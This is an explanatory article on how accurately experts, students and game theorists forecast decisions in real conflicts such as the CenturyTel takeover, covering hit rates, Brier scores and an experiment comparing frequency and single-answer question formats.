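# How accurately experts forecast the decisions of governments, firms and AI developers, and whether the form of the question matters

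## What is being forecast and how accuracy is measured

Forecasting a decision means predicting what a particular person or organisation will choose to do, such as whether a government will sign a treaty, a union will strike or a company will accept a takeover bid. The subject is part of judgmental forecasting, the study of predictions that people make by thinking about a case rather than by running a statistical model, and it draws on game theory, psychology and political science. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) cites survey evidence suggesting that most forecasts of what the parties to a conflict will do are simply an expert's opinion. One empirical question is whether people with professional knowledge forecast decisions better than people without it. Another is whether the wording of the question affects accuracy, with forecasters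 doing better when asked how often each decision would occur across many similar cases than when asked to name the single most likely one. Both questions now apply to AI developers, since outsiders try to anticipate which systems those companies will release, delay or restrict.

### Strategic decisions

A strategic actor is a person or organisation whose best choice depends on what others do. The economist Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, took the word "strategy" from game theory, which distinguishes games of strategy, where players are in this position, from games of skill and games of chance.

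A clear example is the 2001 attempt by Alltel, a telecommunications company in Arkansas, to buy CenturyTel, a smaller one in Louisiana. CenturyTel's managers had earlier offered Alltel only their mobile telephone business, and Alltel had declined, according to Green's *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005). *Alltel wants CenturyTel* (CNN Money, 2001) reports that on 14 August Alltel announced an offer for the whole company at $43 a share, about 40% above that day's closing price, and that CenturyTel replied it was not for sale. The next day CenturyTel said it was talking to several parties about selling the mobile business and had invited Alltel to take part.

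The analysts in CNN Money's *CenturyTel mulls sale* (2001) disagreed about Alltel's offer. One thought CenturyTel probably found $43 too low, while others called the price quite fair. Another calculated how a higher bid of $47 would affect Alltel's earnings. An analyst at Banc of America Securities pointed out that managers and an employee share plan held more than 30% of the votes, which would make it difficult to bypass the board and appeal directly to shareholders. CNN Money's *CenturyTel sues Alltel* (2001) reported that CenturyTel then sued, alleging that Alltel was misleading CenturyTel's shareholders to make them more receptive to a deal, and that Alltel called the suit meritless. Seven months later, Alltel (2002) withdrew its merger offer and announced that it would buy only the mobile business, for $1.65 billion in cash, although it had turned down that kind of deal before the takeover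 fight began.

Forecasts can concern trends, technical capabilities or decisions. In August 2001, the number of mobile customers CenturyTel would have in a year was a trend. Recent figures would have given a decent first guess, because customers as a group do not change their behaviour in response to a forecast. Whether CenturyTel's and Alltel's networks could work as one was a question of capability, which depended on the engineering, whatever either board wanted. What CenturyTel's board would do was a decision. It depended on what Alltel would pay, which depended partly on how long Alltel expected the board to hold out. In AI, whether a developer can build a model that passes a given test is a question of capability, while releasing the model is a decision that also depends on rivals, regulators and customers. The distinction is not always clear, since most capabilities arrive only after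 somebody decides to fund them.

### Why strategic decisions should be hard to forecast

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's weight and the slope determine what happens to the rock, but the person may see the kick coming and dodge or hit back. In another example from the entry, a fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second carries a 10% chance of death from falling rocks, and the third a 20% chance of death from cobras. If nobody is in pursuit, the fugitive will predictably take the safe bridge. But if an armed pursuer on the far bank must pick one bridge to watch, the safe bridge is the obvious choice, so the fugitive should avoid it, the pursuer should expect that, and the reasoning continues without end.

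According to game theory, both should randomise. If the fugitive cares only about surviving and the pursuer only about preventing it, the fugitive should choose the safe bridge with a probability of about 30%, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%. A forecaster who understood the situation perfectly would therefore name the right bridge at most 37% of the time, compared with 33% for a blind guess.

Schelling argued that most real conflicts are bargaining situations, in which the sides also share an interest in avoiding the worst outcomes. A party that makes a threat usually wants the other side to believe it. That should help forecasters, but they may be unable to tell a bluff from a commitment. CenturyTel's board said the company was not for sale and did not sell the company as a whole, but a board that only wanted a higher price might have said the same thing.

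Green and Armstrong add that conflicts tend to be too complex for anyone to think through realistically. There may be more than two parties, each may contain factions, and the parties change as they act and react many times. People who reason through such a sequence tend to treat their best guess about each early step as if it were certain. But if three steps are each 70% likely given the one before, the probability that all three happen is only 34%. People also judge an outcome likely when a similar one comes easily to mind, even though memorable cases are seldom typical.

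Practice does not help much either. Someone who forecasts wars or strikes may wait years for the result, may have changed jobs by then, and may never see a similar case again. The feedback can also be false, because an adversary has reasons to leak misleading information. And the forecast can change the outcome. If management hears a credible prediction of a strike and raises its offer to avoid one, the prediction is scored as wrong, although it may have been sound when it was made.

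Most of this is inferred from psychological research on other tasks. That research gives reason to expect poor forecasts, but it doesn't show how poor, or whether experts are less affected than other people. Experts might be less affected because they can recognize which facts matter. The analyst who counted the votes held by CenturyTel shareholders friendly to the board had evidence that a hostile takeover was much less likely, and a layman could easily have missed its importance.

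### Hit rates and chance

In most research on this question, an expert is someone with professional knowledge of the subject, and a novice is someone without it, usually a university student. The boundary is rough. Green and Armstrong, for example, recruited specialists in conflict management and forecasting as well as specialists in the subject of each dispute. Unaided judgment means thinking about the case without a prescribed method, though participants normally read a description of the situation first.

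Green and Armstrong turned the CenturyTel fight, with the names disguised, into a question with four possible answers. The bid fails completely; the bidder buys the mobile business only; the takeover succeeds at or near $43 a share; or it succeeds at a substantial premium over that. The second answer is correct. The hit rate is the share of forecasts that name the decision the parties actually took, and chance accuracy is the hit rate to expect from picking among the listed options at random, here one in four. The pair used eight conflicts in all, one with six options, three with four and four with three, so that

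chance accuracy = (1 × 1/6 + 3 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/3) ÷ 8 = 2.25 ÷ 8 = 0.281,

or 28%. Each conflict has equal weight in this average, however many people forecast it. There is one wrinkle. A question in the three-option group really listed four answers, but the extra one was "either A or B", so Green left it out of the count and gave anyone who chose it half a hit. A random guesser who could also land on that answer would score 37.5% on the question instead of 33%. That lifts the overall figure only to 29%.

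Someone also has to judge which forecasts count as correct. Green asked five people to compare the listed options with what happened, and for three of the eight conflicts a majority found no option that matched entirely. The scoring also ignores how close a wrong forecast came. In a dispute over an investment, the company bought two new plants. Forecasts of one plant and of none both count as wrong, though the forecast of one would have been more useful to the firm that builds the plants. For six of the conflicts, the researchers listed the options after the conflict was over, whereas someone forecasting a live conflict can't be sure that any list includes the eventual decision.

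To compare two methods, Green uses error reduction, the fall in the share of wrong forecasts as a percentage of the comparison method's share:

error reduction = 100 × [(100 − C) − (100 − X)] ÷ (100 − C),

where C is the hit rate of the comparison method and X that of the method on trial, both in per cent. Game theorists in Green's study had a hit rate of 31%, and forecasts taken from students who acted out the conflicts had one of 62%. Wrong forecasts fell from 69% to 38%, a reduction of 45%. Green reports 47%, having calculated the reduction for each conflict separately and then averaged. The measure needs some care, because the same gain in hits looks larger when the comparison method is already good. A rise from 30% to 35% is an error reduction of 7%, and a rise from 90% to 95% is one of 50%.

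### Scoring probabilities

A hit rate takes no account of how sure the forecaster was. The usual remedy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. The forecaster gives a probability to every option, and the probabilities add up to 1. Once the result is in, the option that occurred gets the value 1 and the rest get 0. The score for one question is then

Brier score = (f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (fᵣ − oᵣ)²,

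where f is the probability given to each option, o its outcome value and r the number of options. The score for a set of questions is the average. Zero is perfect, and the worst possible score is 2, for someone who was certain of an option that did not occur. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* warns of a second version in common use for yes-or-no questions, which counts only the "yes" side and runs from 0 to 1. Its values are exactly half as large, so a permanent fence-sitter at 50% scores 0.25 on one scale and 0.5 on the other.

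A simplified takeover question might have three options: the bidder buys only the mobile business, the bid fails, or the whole company is sold. A cautious forecaster gives these options probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and a bold forecaster gives them 80%, 15% and 5%. If the first option occurs, the cautious forecaster scores 0.6² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.545 and the bold forecaster scores 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.065. The table also shows the scores for the other two outcomes, and for a third forecaster who gives each option the same probability.

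| What occurs | Cautious (40/35/25) | Bold (80/15/5) | Even (one third each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 0.545 | 0.065 | 0.667 |
| Second option | 0.645 | 1.365 | 0.667 |
| Third option | 0.845 | 1.565 | 0.667 |

The cautious and bold forecasters have the same hit rate, since both score a hit in the first row and a miss in the other two. On the Brier score, the bold forecast does 0.48 better than the cautious one when the favourite comes in and 0.72 worse when it does not, so over many such questions boldness improves the score only if the favourite comes in more than 60% of the time. The probability is a large part of a forecast's value to anyone who must act on it. A minister told "80%" will prepare differently from one told "40%", and a hit rate cannot show which number was justified.

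Brier scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly. A forecast that gives every option the same probability scores 0.5 with two options, 0.667 with three, 0.75 with four and 0.833 with six, although it shows no more skill in one case than another. One solution is to divide the forecaster's score by the score of a reference forecast and subtract the result from 1. On the resulting skill score, 0 means the forecaster matched the reference and a negative number means they did worse. The working paper *Fair Skill Brier Score* proposes another adjustment for the number of options and reports support for it in data from two studies by the US intelligence community.

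A good Brier score depends on two separate abilities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events called 70% likely happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. *Brier score composition* (van Gelder, 2015) gives an example in which Australia's central bank made its usual decision at five of seven interest-rate meetings, a base rate of 71%. Someone who predicted the usual decision every time would have a hit rate of 71%, well above the 50% of a coin toss, with no insight into any particular meeting. A forecaster who said "71%" each time would be perfectly calibrated but show no discrimination, and would score 0.204 on the 0-to-1 scale. A forecaster who said 90% before each of the five usual decisions and 60%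 before each of the two exceptions would be poorly calibrated, since the events called 60% likely never happened, but would show discrimination and get a better score of 0.11. This forecaster's hit rate would still be 71%, because 60% still counts as predicting the usual decision.

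## Experiments comparing experts with novices

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked specialists and students to forecast decisions in eight real conflicts, including the CenturyTel takeover. The specialists were correct in 32% of 106 forecasts and the students in 29% of 169. Picking at random would have been correct 28% of the time.

Most people expect a wider gap between experts and novices. Before giving talks on forecasting, Green and Armstrong asked 77 audience members, mostly academics and students, how accurate each group would be. The audiences were told that chance accuracy was 28%, and they expected 30% from novices and 45% from experts. The researchers excluded answers below 28% because they thought it unlikely that any method would do worse than chance, although both groups did so on some of the conflicts. The expected figures may therefore be slightly too high.

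### The eight conflicts

Three of the conflicts were about pay. In 2000, nurses at a New Zealand hospital company had just held a one-day strike for a 7% rise, after turning down an offer of 5% with no new contract for two years. In 1982, players in America's National Football League demanded 55% of the clubs' gross revenue and threatened to strike. At a New Zealand students' association, a new manager had regraded jobs, which put the top of one long-serving employee's salary band below her current pay. Forecasters had to predict the outcome of a meeting with a mediator.

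Another three were commercial. One was the CenturyTel takeover. In another, from 1961, the household appliance maker Philco proposed displaying its goods in supermarkets and letting shoppers use their grocery receipts to cut their monthly instalments. The question was whether a supermarket chain would agree, and for how long. In the third, from 1975, a British Steel committee had to decide whether to buy two new plants, one or none. The company's planners had just reported that it hardly needed the plants and that they would cost more to run than existing technology, but the chairman wanted two.

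The last two involved governments. In the late 1960s, artists in the Netherlands occupied the most valuable room of a museum. They wanted easier entry to a state scheme that bought artists' work, and no limit on how long they could stay in it. In 1975, Syria reduced the flow of the Euphrates by filling a new dam. Iraq, which lies downstream, threatened to bomb the dam, and both countries moved troops to the border.

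The researchers hid most of these identities. The Netherlands became Histavia, Iraq became Deltaland, and British Steel became a manufacturer of "product". They left the football dispute under its own name, which was two decades old by the time the experts saw it. Each description was at most two pages long, with notes on the main characters and a list of three to six possible decisions. Participants had to say whether they recognised the case, and the researchers discarded eight responses from experts who had correctly identified a case.

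Green recruited experts by emailing specialist mailing lists in conflict management, employment relations, marketing, political science and forecasting. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) estimated the response rate at about 1.3%. Sixty-six people took part, including four graduate students who stood in for their professors. Green sent people conflicts that suited their speciality, and they chose which to answer.

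### Results for experts and students

The table gives the hit rates for each conflict, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

| Conflict | What happened | Chance | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest | The government gave in | 17% | 5% (39) | 10% (20) |
| Philco's supermarket plan | The chain agreed to a long-term arrangement | 33% | 5% (42) | 38% (17) |
| CenturyTel takeover | Alltel bought only the mobile business | 25% | 10% (10) | 0% (8) |
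| American football pay | A strike for most of the season | 25% | 27% (15) | 18% (11) |
| British Steel investment | The company bought two plants | 33% | 29% (21) | 36% (14) |
| Students' association grievance | Several options fitted in part | 25% | 44% (9) | 31% (13) |
| Euphrates dispute | Syria released more water | 33% | 45% (11) | 50% (8) |
| Nurses' pay | A compromise | 33% | 68% (22) | 73% (15) |
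| Average over conflicts | | 28% | 29% (169) | 32% (106) |

Accuracy depended far more on the conflict than on who was forecasting. Across the eight conflicts, novices' hit rates ranged from 5% to 68% and experts' from 0% to 73%, while the two groups' averages were only three percentage points apart. The groups also tended to succeed and fail on the same conflicts, with a correlation of about 0.8 between their hit rates. The nurses' dispute, for example, was easy for both students and specialists in industrial relations.

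The experts' small lead comes entirely from the supermarket plan conflict, where they scored 38% and the novices 5%. Without it, the novices average 33% and the experts 31%. The lead on the supermarket plan is itself doubtful, because 13 students who later answered the same question for another experiment also scored 38%.

Experts scored below chance on three conflicts and novices on four, and both groups did so on the artists' protest and the CenturyTel takeover. Uninformed guessing should give a score near chance, so a score well below it suggests that something in the case misled people. With CenturyTel, it was fairly clearly the statement that the bidder had already refused to buy the mobile business alone, because its policy was to offer a full service in any new territory. A careful reader would have ruled out a mobile-only deal for that reason, and none of the eight experts predicted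 the one that took place.

### Experience and confidence

An average for all experts could hide a few very good ones, so Green and Armstrong asked the experts how many years they had worked as conflict management specialists. Those with less than five years' experience were right in 36% of 57 forecasts, and those with more were right in 29% of 48. Because the samples are small, the seven-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it is no reason to prefer beginners. The result is some evidence against the idea that long practice makes forecasters much better, which fits the lack of feedback in this kind of work. But years as a conflict management specialist is a poor measure of expertise for many of the participants. A professor of marketing, for example, might know a great deal about supermarkets without ever having worked as a conflict management specialist.

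The journal version of the study, *The Ombudsman* (Green, 2007), also reported that the experts were confident in their forecasts, although the forecasts were not much more accurate than guesses. In the questionnaire that Green and Armstrong reproduced in 2004, experts rated from 0 to 10 how likely it was that taking more time would change their forecast. There was no direct question about how sure they were.

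It is hard to tell from such a question whether the experts were overconfident. An expert might answer 0 because the forecast seems almost certainly right, or because the case seems unpredictable and another hour of thought would not help. If the researchers had required a probability from everyone, they could have distinguished these two reasons and checked calibration.

### Game theorists

Audiences at the talks expected game theorists, who study strategic choice, to forecast better than other experts. Their median guess was that game theorists would be right 50% of the time. For *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) contacted 558 game theorists, most of them members of the Game Theory Society, and 21 replied with forecasts. Across six conflicts they were right 37% of the time, compared with 28% for people with no special knowledge and 27% for chance.

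This apparent benefit from expertise depends on one case that Green later dropped. In it, the board of a drug company was in conflict with consumers of the drug Panalba, who took no part in the decision. Game theorists were right in 84% of their forecasts of the board's decision, and novices in 34%. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) left the case out on the grounds that it involved no interaction between the parties. On the other five conflicts, game theorists averaged 28% accuracy and novices 27%, while random guessing would have averaged 28%.

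A possible explanation, which Green took from the economist Herbert Gintis, is that people tend to act on calculated self-interest in anonymous settings where nobody is reacting to them, but often behave differently when they deal with each other directly. The drug company's board was in an anonymous setting of this kind. If this explanation is right, the game theorists did well on the only conflict that standard economics could have handled without game theory.

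Erev and colleagues, and Goodwin, suggested in 2002 that the choice of conflicts might have been unfair to game theory, because game theorists might be better at some types of conflict than others. Green tested this in his 2005 study by looking up the real conflicts that game theorists had tried to forecast in their publications, such as civil unrest, the response of existing firms to a new competitor, and disputes over shared resources. He then added three similar conflicts: the CenturyTel takeover, the Euphrates dispute and the students' association grievance. The game theorists did somewhat better on these, with 39% accuracy against 33% for students.

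Over all eight conflicts, however, 31% of the 101 forecasts by 23 game theorists were right, the same share as for the 354 forecasts by students. The student total is larger than the 169 in the table because it includes 185 forecasts from an experiment on question wording. Adding these also reduces the lead of the conflict and subject experts over students from three percentage points to one.

More experience did not help the game theorists either. Those with less than five years in the field scored 38%, and the rest scored 29%. Combining their forecasts would not have helped much, because the answer most of them favoured was correct in only three of the eight conflicts. Combining forecasts helps when people make different errors, but many of the game theorists made the same ones.

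The game theorists' most common answers in the 2002 study illustrate their errors. For the artists' protest, the most common forecast was a compromise in which the government relaxed the entry rules and extended the time limit by a few years, but the government gave the artists everything they asked for. Most expected the supermarket chain to accept Philco's plan only as a short-term promotion, and most expected British Steel to buy no plants. In the football dispute, 88% correctly forecast a strike, but they were evenly divided over whether it would be short, medium or long.

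In all four cases, the parties went further than the typical forecaster thought they would. A habit of expecting moderate outcomes would explain these mistakes, and also the good scores on the nurses' dispute, which ended in a compromise. It would not explain the forecasts for the CenturyTel takeover, where a partial deal was the right answer and none of the seven game theorists who tried that conflict chose it.

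These results may not count against game theory itself. A game theorist would normally write down the players, their possible moves and what each stands to gain, and then work out which choices are stable. Green did not require any of that. He defined the method as whatever game theorists do with a practical forecasting problem, and asked them to describe their approach in a few words. Five economics students, who did not know who had written the descriptions, rated them from 0 to 10 for signs that the writer had applied game theory, and the average was 2.2. In 2005 Green acknowledged that he had no evidence that anyone had built a formal model.

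The students also rated how much knowledge of game theory each description showed. Forecasts with a rating of 3 or more were right 48% of the time, and the others 33%. With only 33 forecasts in the higher group, this difference could easily be due to chance, but a serious attempt at modelling might still do better. Such an attempt would be expensive, and might be impossible with the information available. Of the 90 game theorists who explained why they would not take part, most said they were too busy, four wanted more information, and six thought it inappropriate to apply game theory to such problems, with one calling it "a mediocre predictor of actual behaviour".

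Armstrong argued that the design had favoured the game theorists. They had volunteered, they knew Green would publish their names, and they presumably wanted their field to do well, while many of the students took part only because they were in class that day. He suggested repeating the exercise with adults of similar background who knew no game theory. The specialists in the eight-conflict study resemble such a group, and they scored 32%, almost the same as the game theorists.

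Armstrong had a stake in this work, having written four of the six conflict descriptions and supplied much of the earlier data. He had also told Green, with the editor's permission, that the *International Journal of Forecasting* would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' concerns. Some reviewers thought the samples were too small. Armstrong replied that surveys of expert opinion need only five to 20 experts, since each of them draws on knowledge of how many people behave. That is reasonable advice for making a single forecast, but comparing the hit rates of two groups requires many more forecasts and, above all, many more conflicts.

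Green (2002) also answered the commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict*, arguing that their concerns did not threaten his main conclusion that role-playing works better than game theory or unaided judgment. The finding that experts are no better than novices has to be defended separately.

### Limits of the design

A gap of three points between experts and novices is small compared with the uncertainty around it. If all the forecasts were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

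√(0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 106 + 0.29 × 0.71 ÷ 169) = 0.057,

or 5.7 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 11 points either way. So the experts' true advantage could be anywhere from minus 8 points to plus 14.

The forecasts are not fully independent, since many people forecast several conflicts and all the forecasts concern the same eight. If the eight conflicts are treated as the sample, the margin of error is about 12 points, and the 15-point advantage that audiences had expected is at the edge of the range. The study is therefore decent evidence against a very large advantage for experts. It can't distinguish an advantage of five or ten points from none, and ten points would be worth paying for in a takeover battle or a war.

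The experts' judgment may also not have been entirely unaided. Green and Armstrong collected these forecasts during a study of structured analogies, a method in which experts list similar past cases and rate how closely they match. Only 62 of the 106 forecasts came from experts who had simply been asked what would happen. The other 44, including all the expert forecasts for the CenturyTel and Euphrates conflicts, came from experts who had been asked for analogies and could not think of any.

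This could have made experts look worse than they are, because someone who cannot recall a single similar case may not know the subject well. It seems not to have. The 44 forecasts were right 34% of the time. The published percentages imply that the other 62 were right about 32% of the time on the six conflicts they covered, where novices averaged 30% and chance was 28%.

The experts and novices also worked under different conditions. The experts worked unpaid and by email. They could take as long as they liked and look things up, and Green and Armstrong had encouraged some of them to talk to colleagues. Only some of the novices were students paid $20 to make forecasts in a lecture theatre, although Green and Armstrong describe the whole group that way. The forecast counts in Green's 2002 paper show that 83 of the 169 novice forecasts came from earlier studies by Armstrong and his colleagues,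 in which some participants discussed the case in pairs. Others took the papers home, and a doctor and a planning consultant were among those who forecast the British Steel decision.

Most of these differences should have favoured the experts, which makes their failure to outperform the novices more convincing. Motivation might have favoured the students, since a busy professor answering an email may give a case less attention than a student who has to stay in the room. But the game theorists who spent longer on their forecasts were no more accurate than those who spent less time.

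The disguises are a more serious problem because they hid who the parties were. An expert on the Middle East in 1975 would have known something about the Syrian and Iraqi leaders, their earlier quarrels and how often each had carried out a threat, but that knowledge was useless once the countries were called Midistan and Deltaland. The descriptions also gave novices some of the facts that an expert would normally have to supply, such as the share of votes held by CenturyTel's managers and employees.

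The experiment therefore tested whether a general background in conflict, or in a subject such as labour relations, helps someone who has the same short summary as everyone else. That situation resembles a commentator's when asked about an unfamiliar dispute more than that of a diplomat who has dealt with the same government for ten years. Green and Armstrong nevertheless concluded that expert judgment should not be used to predict decisions in conflicts. The journal's publisher, INFORMS, went further in a press release, *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, in which Green applied the finding to Iran's nuclear programme. Specialists on Iran know which government they are forecasting, so the experiment can't show that they are no better than students.

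The answer lists, most of them written after the event, affected both groups equally, so they matter less when comparing experts with novices than when comparing either group with chance. Novices did best on the three conflicts for which Green's raters found no complete match (the grievance, the Euphrates dispute and the nurses' dispute). One reason may be that a vague option, such as "a compromise was reached", is easy to choose and hard to prove wrong.

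Without these three conflicts, novices average 15% and experts 20%, both clearly below the 27% expected from chance. The experts' lead over novices again comes entirely from the supermarket plan. Even with credit for near misses, the experts do little better than chance. Green's five raters also scored each option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast, and the game theorists' choices averaged 4.3, compared with 4.1 for options chosen at random.

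Scores this low may reflect how researchers choose conflicts. A dispute that ends as expected makes a dull case study, so a collection of memorable ones probably contains too many surprises. Armstrong considered this possibility and found no sign of bias, because role-playing reduced errors by about as much on the easy conflicts as on the hard ones. That result supports role-playing, but it doesn't show that the conflicts were typical. If they were unusually surprising, unaided judgment may do better than 30% on ordinary disputes, and experts might have more of an advantage there, because knowing what usually happens would more often lead to the right answer.

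The same two researchers ran the closest later test. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* describes a 2011 study with 27 naval postgraduate students as the experts and 103 second-year organisational behaviour students as the novices. Both groups used role thinking, which means imagining the conflict from each party's position before forecasting. The experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, with chance again at 28%. The study is not an exact replication because the participants followed a prescribed method, and the naval postgraduates may have known little more than the other students about non-military disputes.

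## The experiment on frequency and single-answer questions

The experts and novices in the eight-conflict study answered a question about one particular dispute, and Green and Armstrong were concerned that this wording might have made their forecasts less accurate. They therefore gave some of the conflicts to another 52 students. One group chose the most likely decision (the single-answer format), and the other estimated how many of 100 similar situations would end in each decision (the frequency format). Both groups were right 33% of the time, which surprised the researchers, who had thought that frequencies might help.

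They illustrate the difference with the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. A forecaster can ask how likely the United States is to sign it, or in what proportion of cases the United States would sign a treaty that brought certain harm to its interests in return for uncertain benefits.

### Reasons to expect frequencies to help

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky drew this distinction in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. Singular information is evidence about the case at hand, and distributional information is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, the plot and the author are singular information, while the usual sales of novels are distributional information. They argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable, and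 that this is perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction.

People underestimate how long projects will take. A builder may reason that a strike, a late delivery and unusually bad weather are each unlikely, and so expect to finish on time. But if ten independent things could go wrong, each with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A builder who asks how long similar buildings usually take can allow for delays without predicting their causes.

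Kahneman and Tversky also thought that the wording of a question could change how people approach it. An expert who is asked what a new product will cost to develop is likely to add up the component costs. The same expert is more likely to remember how far other projects overran if the question is by what percentage the cost will exceed the budget.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, called these two approaches the inside view and the outside view. They described a team in Israel, joined by Kahneman in 1976, that was writing a school curriculum on decision making. Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a curriculum specialist on the team how long similar teams had needed. The specialist said about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven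 years. The team finished about eight years later.

The specialist already knew about the other teams but did not mention them until Kahneman asked. This suggests that a different question could improve a forecast without giving the forecaster any new facts. It is only one anecdote, though, and Kahneman later wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of the outside view in this case was surely a fluke. He thought the outside view would usually give a rough idea of the right answer if the forecaster chose a suitable reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison.

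Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, gave a different reason to expect an improvement. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)],

where s stands for support, roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. Suppose "the bid fails" has a support of 4 and "the bid succeeds" has a support of 6, so that people judge failure 40% likely. If the description becomes "the bid fails because the board refuses, regulators object or the bidder runs short of money", more reasons come to mind. Support for failure might rise to 6 and its judged probability to 50%, although the event is the same.

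When people judge several possible outcomes separately, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 100%. Tversky and Koehler found that this excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. According to Green and Armstrong, their explanation was that people who picture a whole class of situations think of more ways each outcome could happen. The benefit of asking for frequencies could be small in this experiment, however, because the researchers had already largely spelled out the alternatives by giving both groups the same list of possible decisions.

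The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (1996) developed Gigerenzer's (1991) suggestion that the mind represents many kinds of probability as frequencies. In *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, they argued that some mental mechanisms take in frequencies and produce frequencies, so people may reason well about counts but badly about the probability of a single event.

Cosmides and Tooby tested this on a medical problem that people usually get wrong. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test for it also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Many people conclude that someone who tests positive is 95% likely to have the disease. But among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people and the one who is ill will test positive, so the correct answer is one in 51, or about 2%. When the problem was expressed in frequencies, 76% of participants got it right, and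 92% did so in the version the researchers considered closest to natural conditions.

That is an impressive result, but the problem contains every number needed to solve it. The mechanisms that Cosmides and Tooby proposed need frequencies as input, and the description of a takeover battle provides none, so students must produce a frequency themselves when asked how many of 100 bids would fail.

Some psychologists were sceptical before Green and Armstrong ran their experiment. Griffin and Buehler (1999), in *Frequency, probability, and prediction*, questioned whether using frequencies was an easy way to correct errors of judgment, and found that frequency predictions were no more accurate than judgments about single cases. Kahneman and Tversky had also been cautious, writing in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures, and that distributional information would give some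 protection against wildly unrealistic predictions but could not guarantee accurate ones.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers paid each student the equivalent of US$20 and randomly assigned them to one of the two formats. Each student in the single-answer group received a different sequence of four of the eight conflicts, and the frequency group received matching sequences. The students had about 30 minutes to read each description and answer the question. The researchers excluded the responses of the four students who said they recognised a conflict.

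In the question about the disguised CenturyTel takeover, for example, students in the single-answer group had to say which of the four listed outcomes had resolved the stand-off. Students in the frequency group had to assume that there were 100 situations like this one and write down how many would end in each outcome. The rest of the material was identical.

The researchers then turned each set of frequencies into a single forecast by taking the option with the highest number. If a student wrote 45 for the purchase of the mobile business alone and smaller numbers for the other three outcomes, that purchase became the student's forecast. They dropped ten answers in which two or more options tied for first.

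The single-answer form also let students give percentages if they preferred, so they could still express doubt. The experiment therefore mainly tested the effect of telling students to imagine 100 similar situations, rather than the effect of letting them spread a forecast over several options.

### Results by conflict

The table gives the hit rates, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

| Conflict | Chance | Frequency format | Single-answer format |
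|---|---|---|---|
| American football pay | 25% | 0% (12) | 9% (11) |
| Dutch artists' protest | 17% | 10% (10) | 0% (11) |
| Philco's supermarket plan | 33% | 23% (13) | 38% (13) |
| Students' association grievance | 25% | 11% (9) | 46% (13) |
| CenturyTel takeover | 25% | 50% (12) | 25% (12) |
| British Steel investment | 33% | 40% (10) | 42% (12) |
| Euphrates dispute | 33% | 67% (12) | 42% (12) |
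| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% (11) | 58% (12) |
| Average over conflicts | 28% | 33% (89) | 33% (96) |

Each format did better on four of the eight conflicts. Each hit rate is based on only nine to 13 forecasts, so a single student can change it by 8 to 11 percentage points. The widest gap was on the students' association grievance, where one of nine students was right in the frequency format and six of 13 in the single-answer format. If the format made no difference, a gap at least that wide in the same direction would still occur about one time in ten on a single conflict, and a similar gap was more likely to occur somewhere among eight.

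In the takeover case, none of the eight experts in the main study had predicted that Alltel would buy only the mobile business. Half of the students in the frequency group gave that outcome the highest number, and a quarter of the single-answer group chose it. The difference is only three students, but thinking about many takeover fights may have reminded the frequency group that bidders often settle for part of what they wanted.

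As in the comparison of experts with novices, the two groups tended to find the same conflicts hard. The rank correlation between their hit rates was 0.59. Both did badly on the football dispute and the artists' protest but well on the nurses' dispute.

Only 54% of the students' frequency answers added up to 100, while 35% came to more and 11% to less. Green and Armstrong pointed out that the totals above or below 100 were not necessarily due to bad arithmetic, since the options may have overlapped or left something out. For example, a student could reasonably regard the purchase of the mobile business alone as a complete failure of the bid for the whole company, and count the same situations twice. The high totals may also reflect the excess that Tversky and Koehler described, which was smaller for frequencies but did not disappear.

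Green and Armstrong assumed that a student whose numbers added up to 120 had still ranked the options as intended. They also repeated the analysis without the answers that didn't add up correctly, and found that 29% of the remaining 48 frequency forecasts were right, compared with 32% of the remaining 93 single-answer forecasts. Faulty totals therefore do not seem to have hidden a benefit from the frequency format.

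### How much the experiment could detect

Random assignment makes this a cleaner comparison than the one between experts and novices, who had worked under different conditions. The main difficulty is the size of the sample. If all the forecasts were independent, the standard error of the difference between the formats would be

√(0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 89 + 0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 96) = 0.069,

or about 7 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 14 points either way. The forecasts are not fully independent, since most students contributed several. Treating the eight conflicts as the sample instead gives a margin of about 17 points. The experiment is evidence against a dramatic improvement, but the frequency format could still raise the hit rate by ten points, or lower it by as much. Ten points would be well worth having, because rewording a question costs almost nothing.

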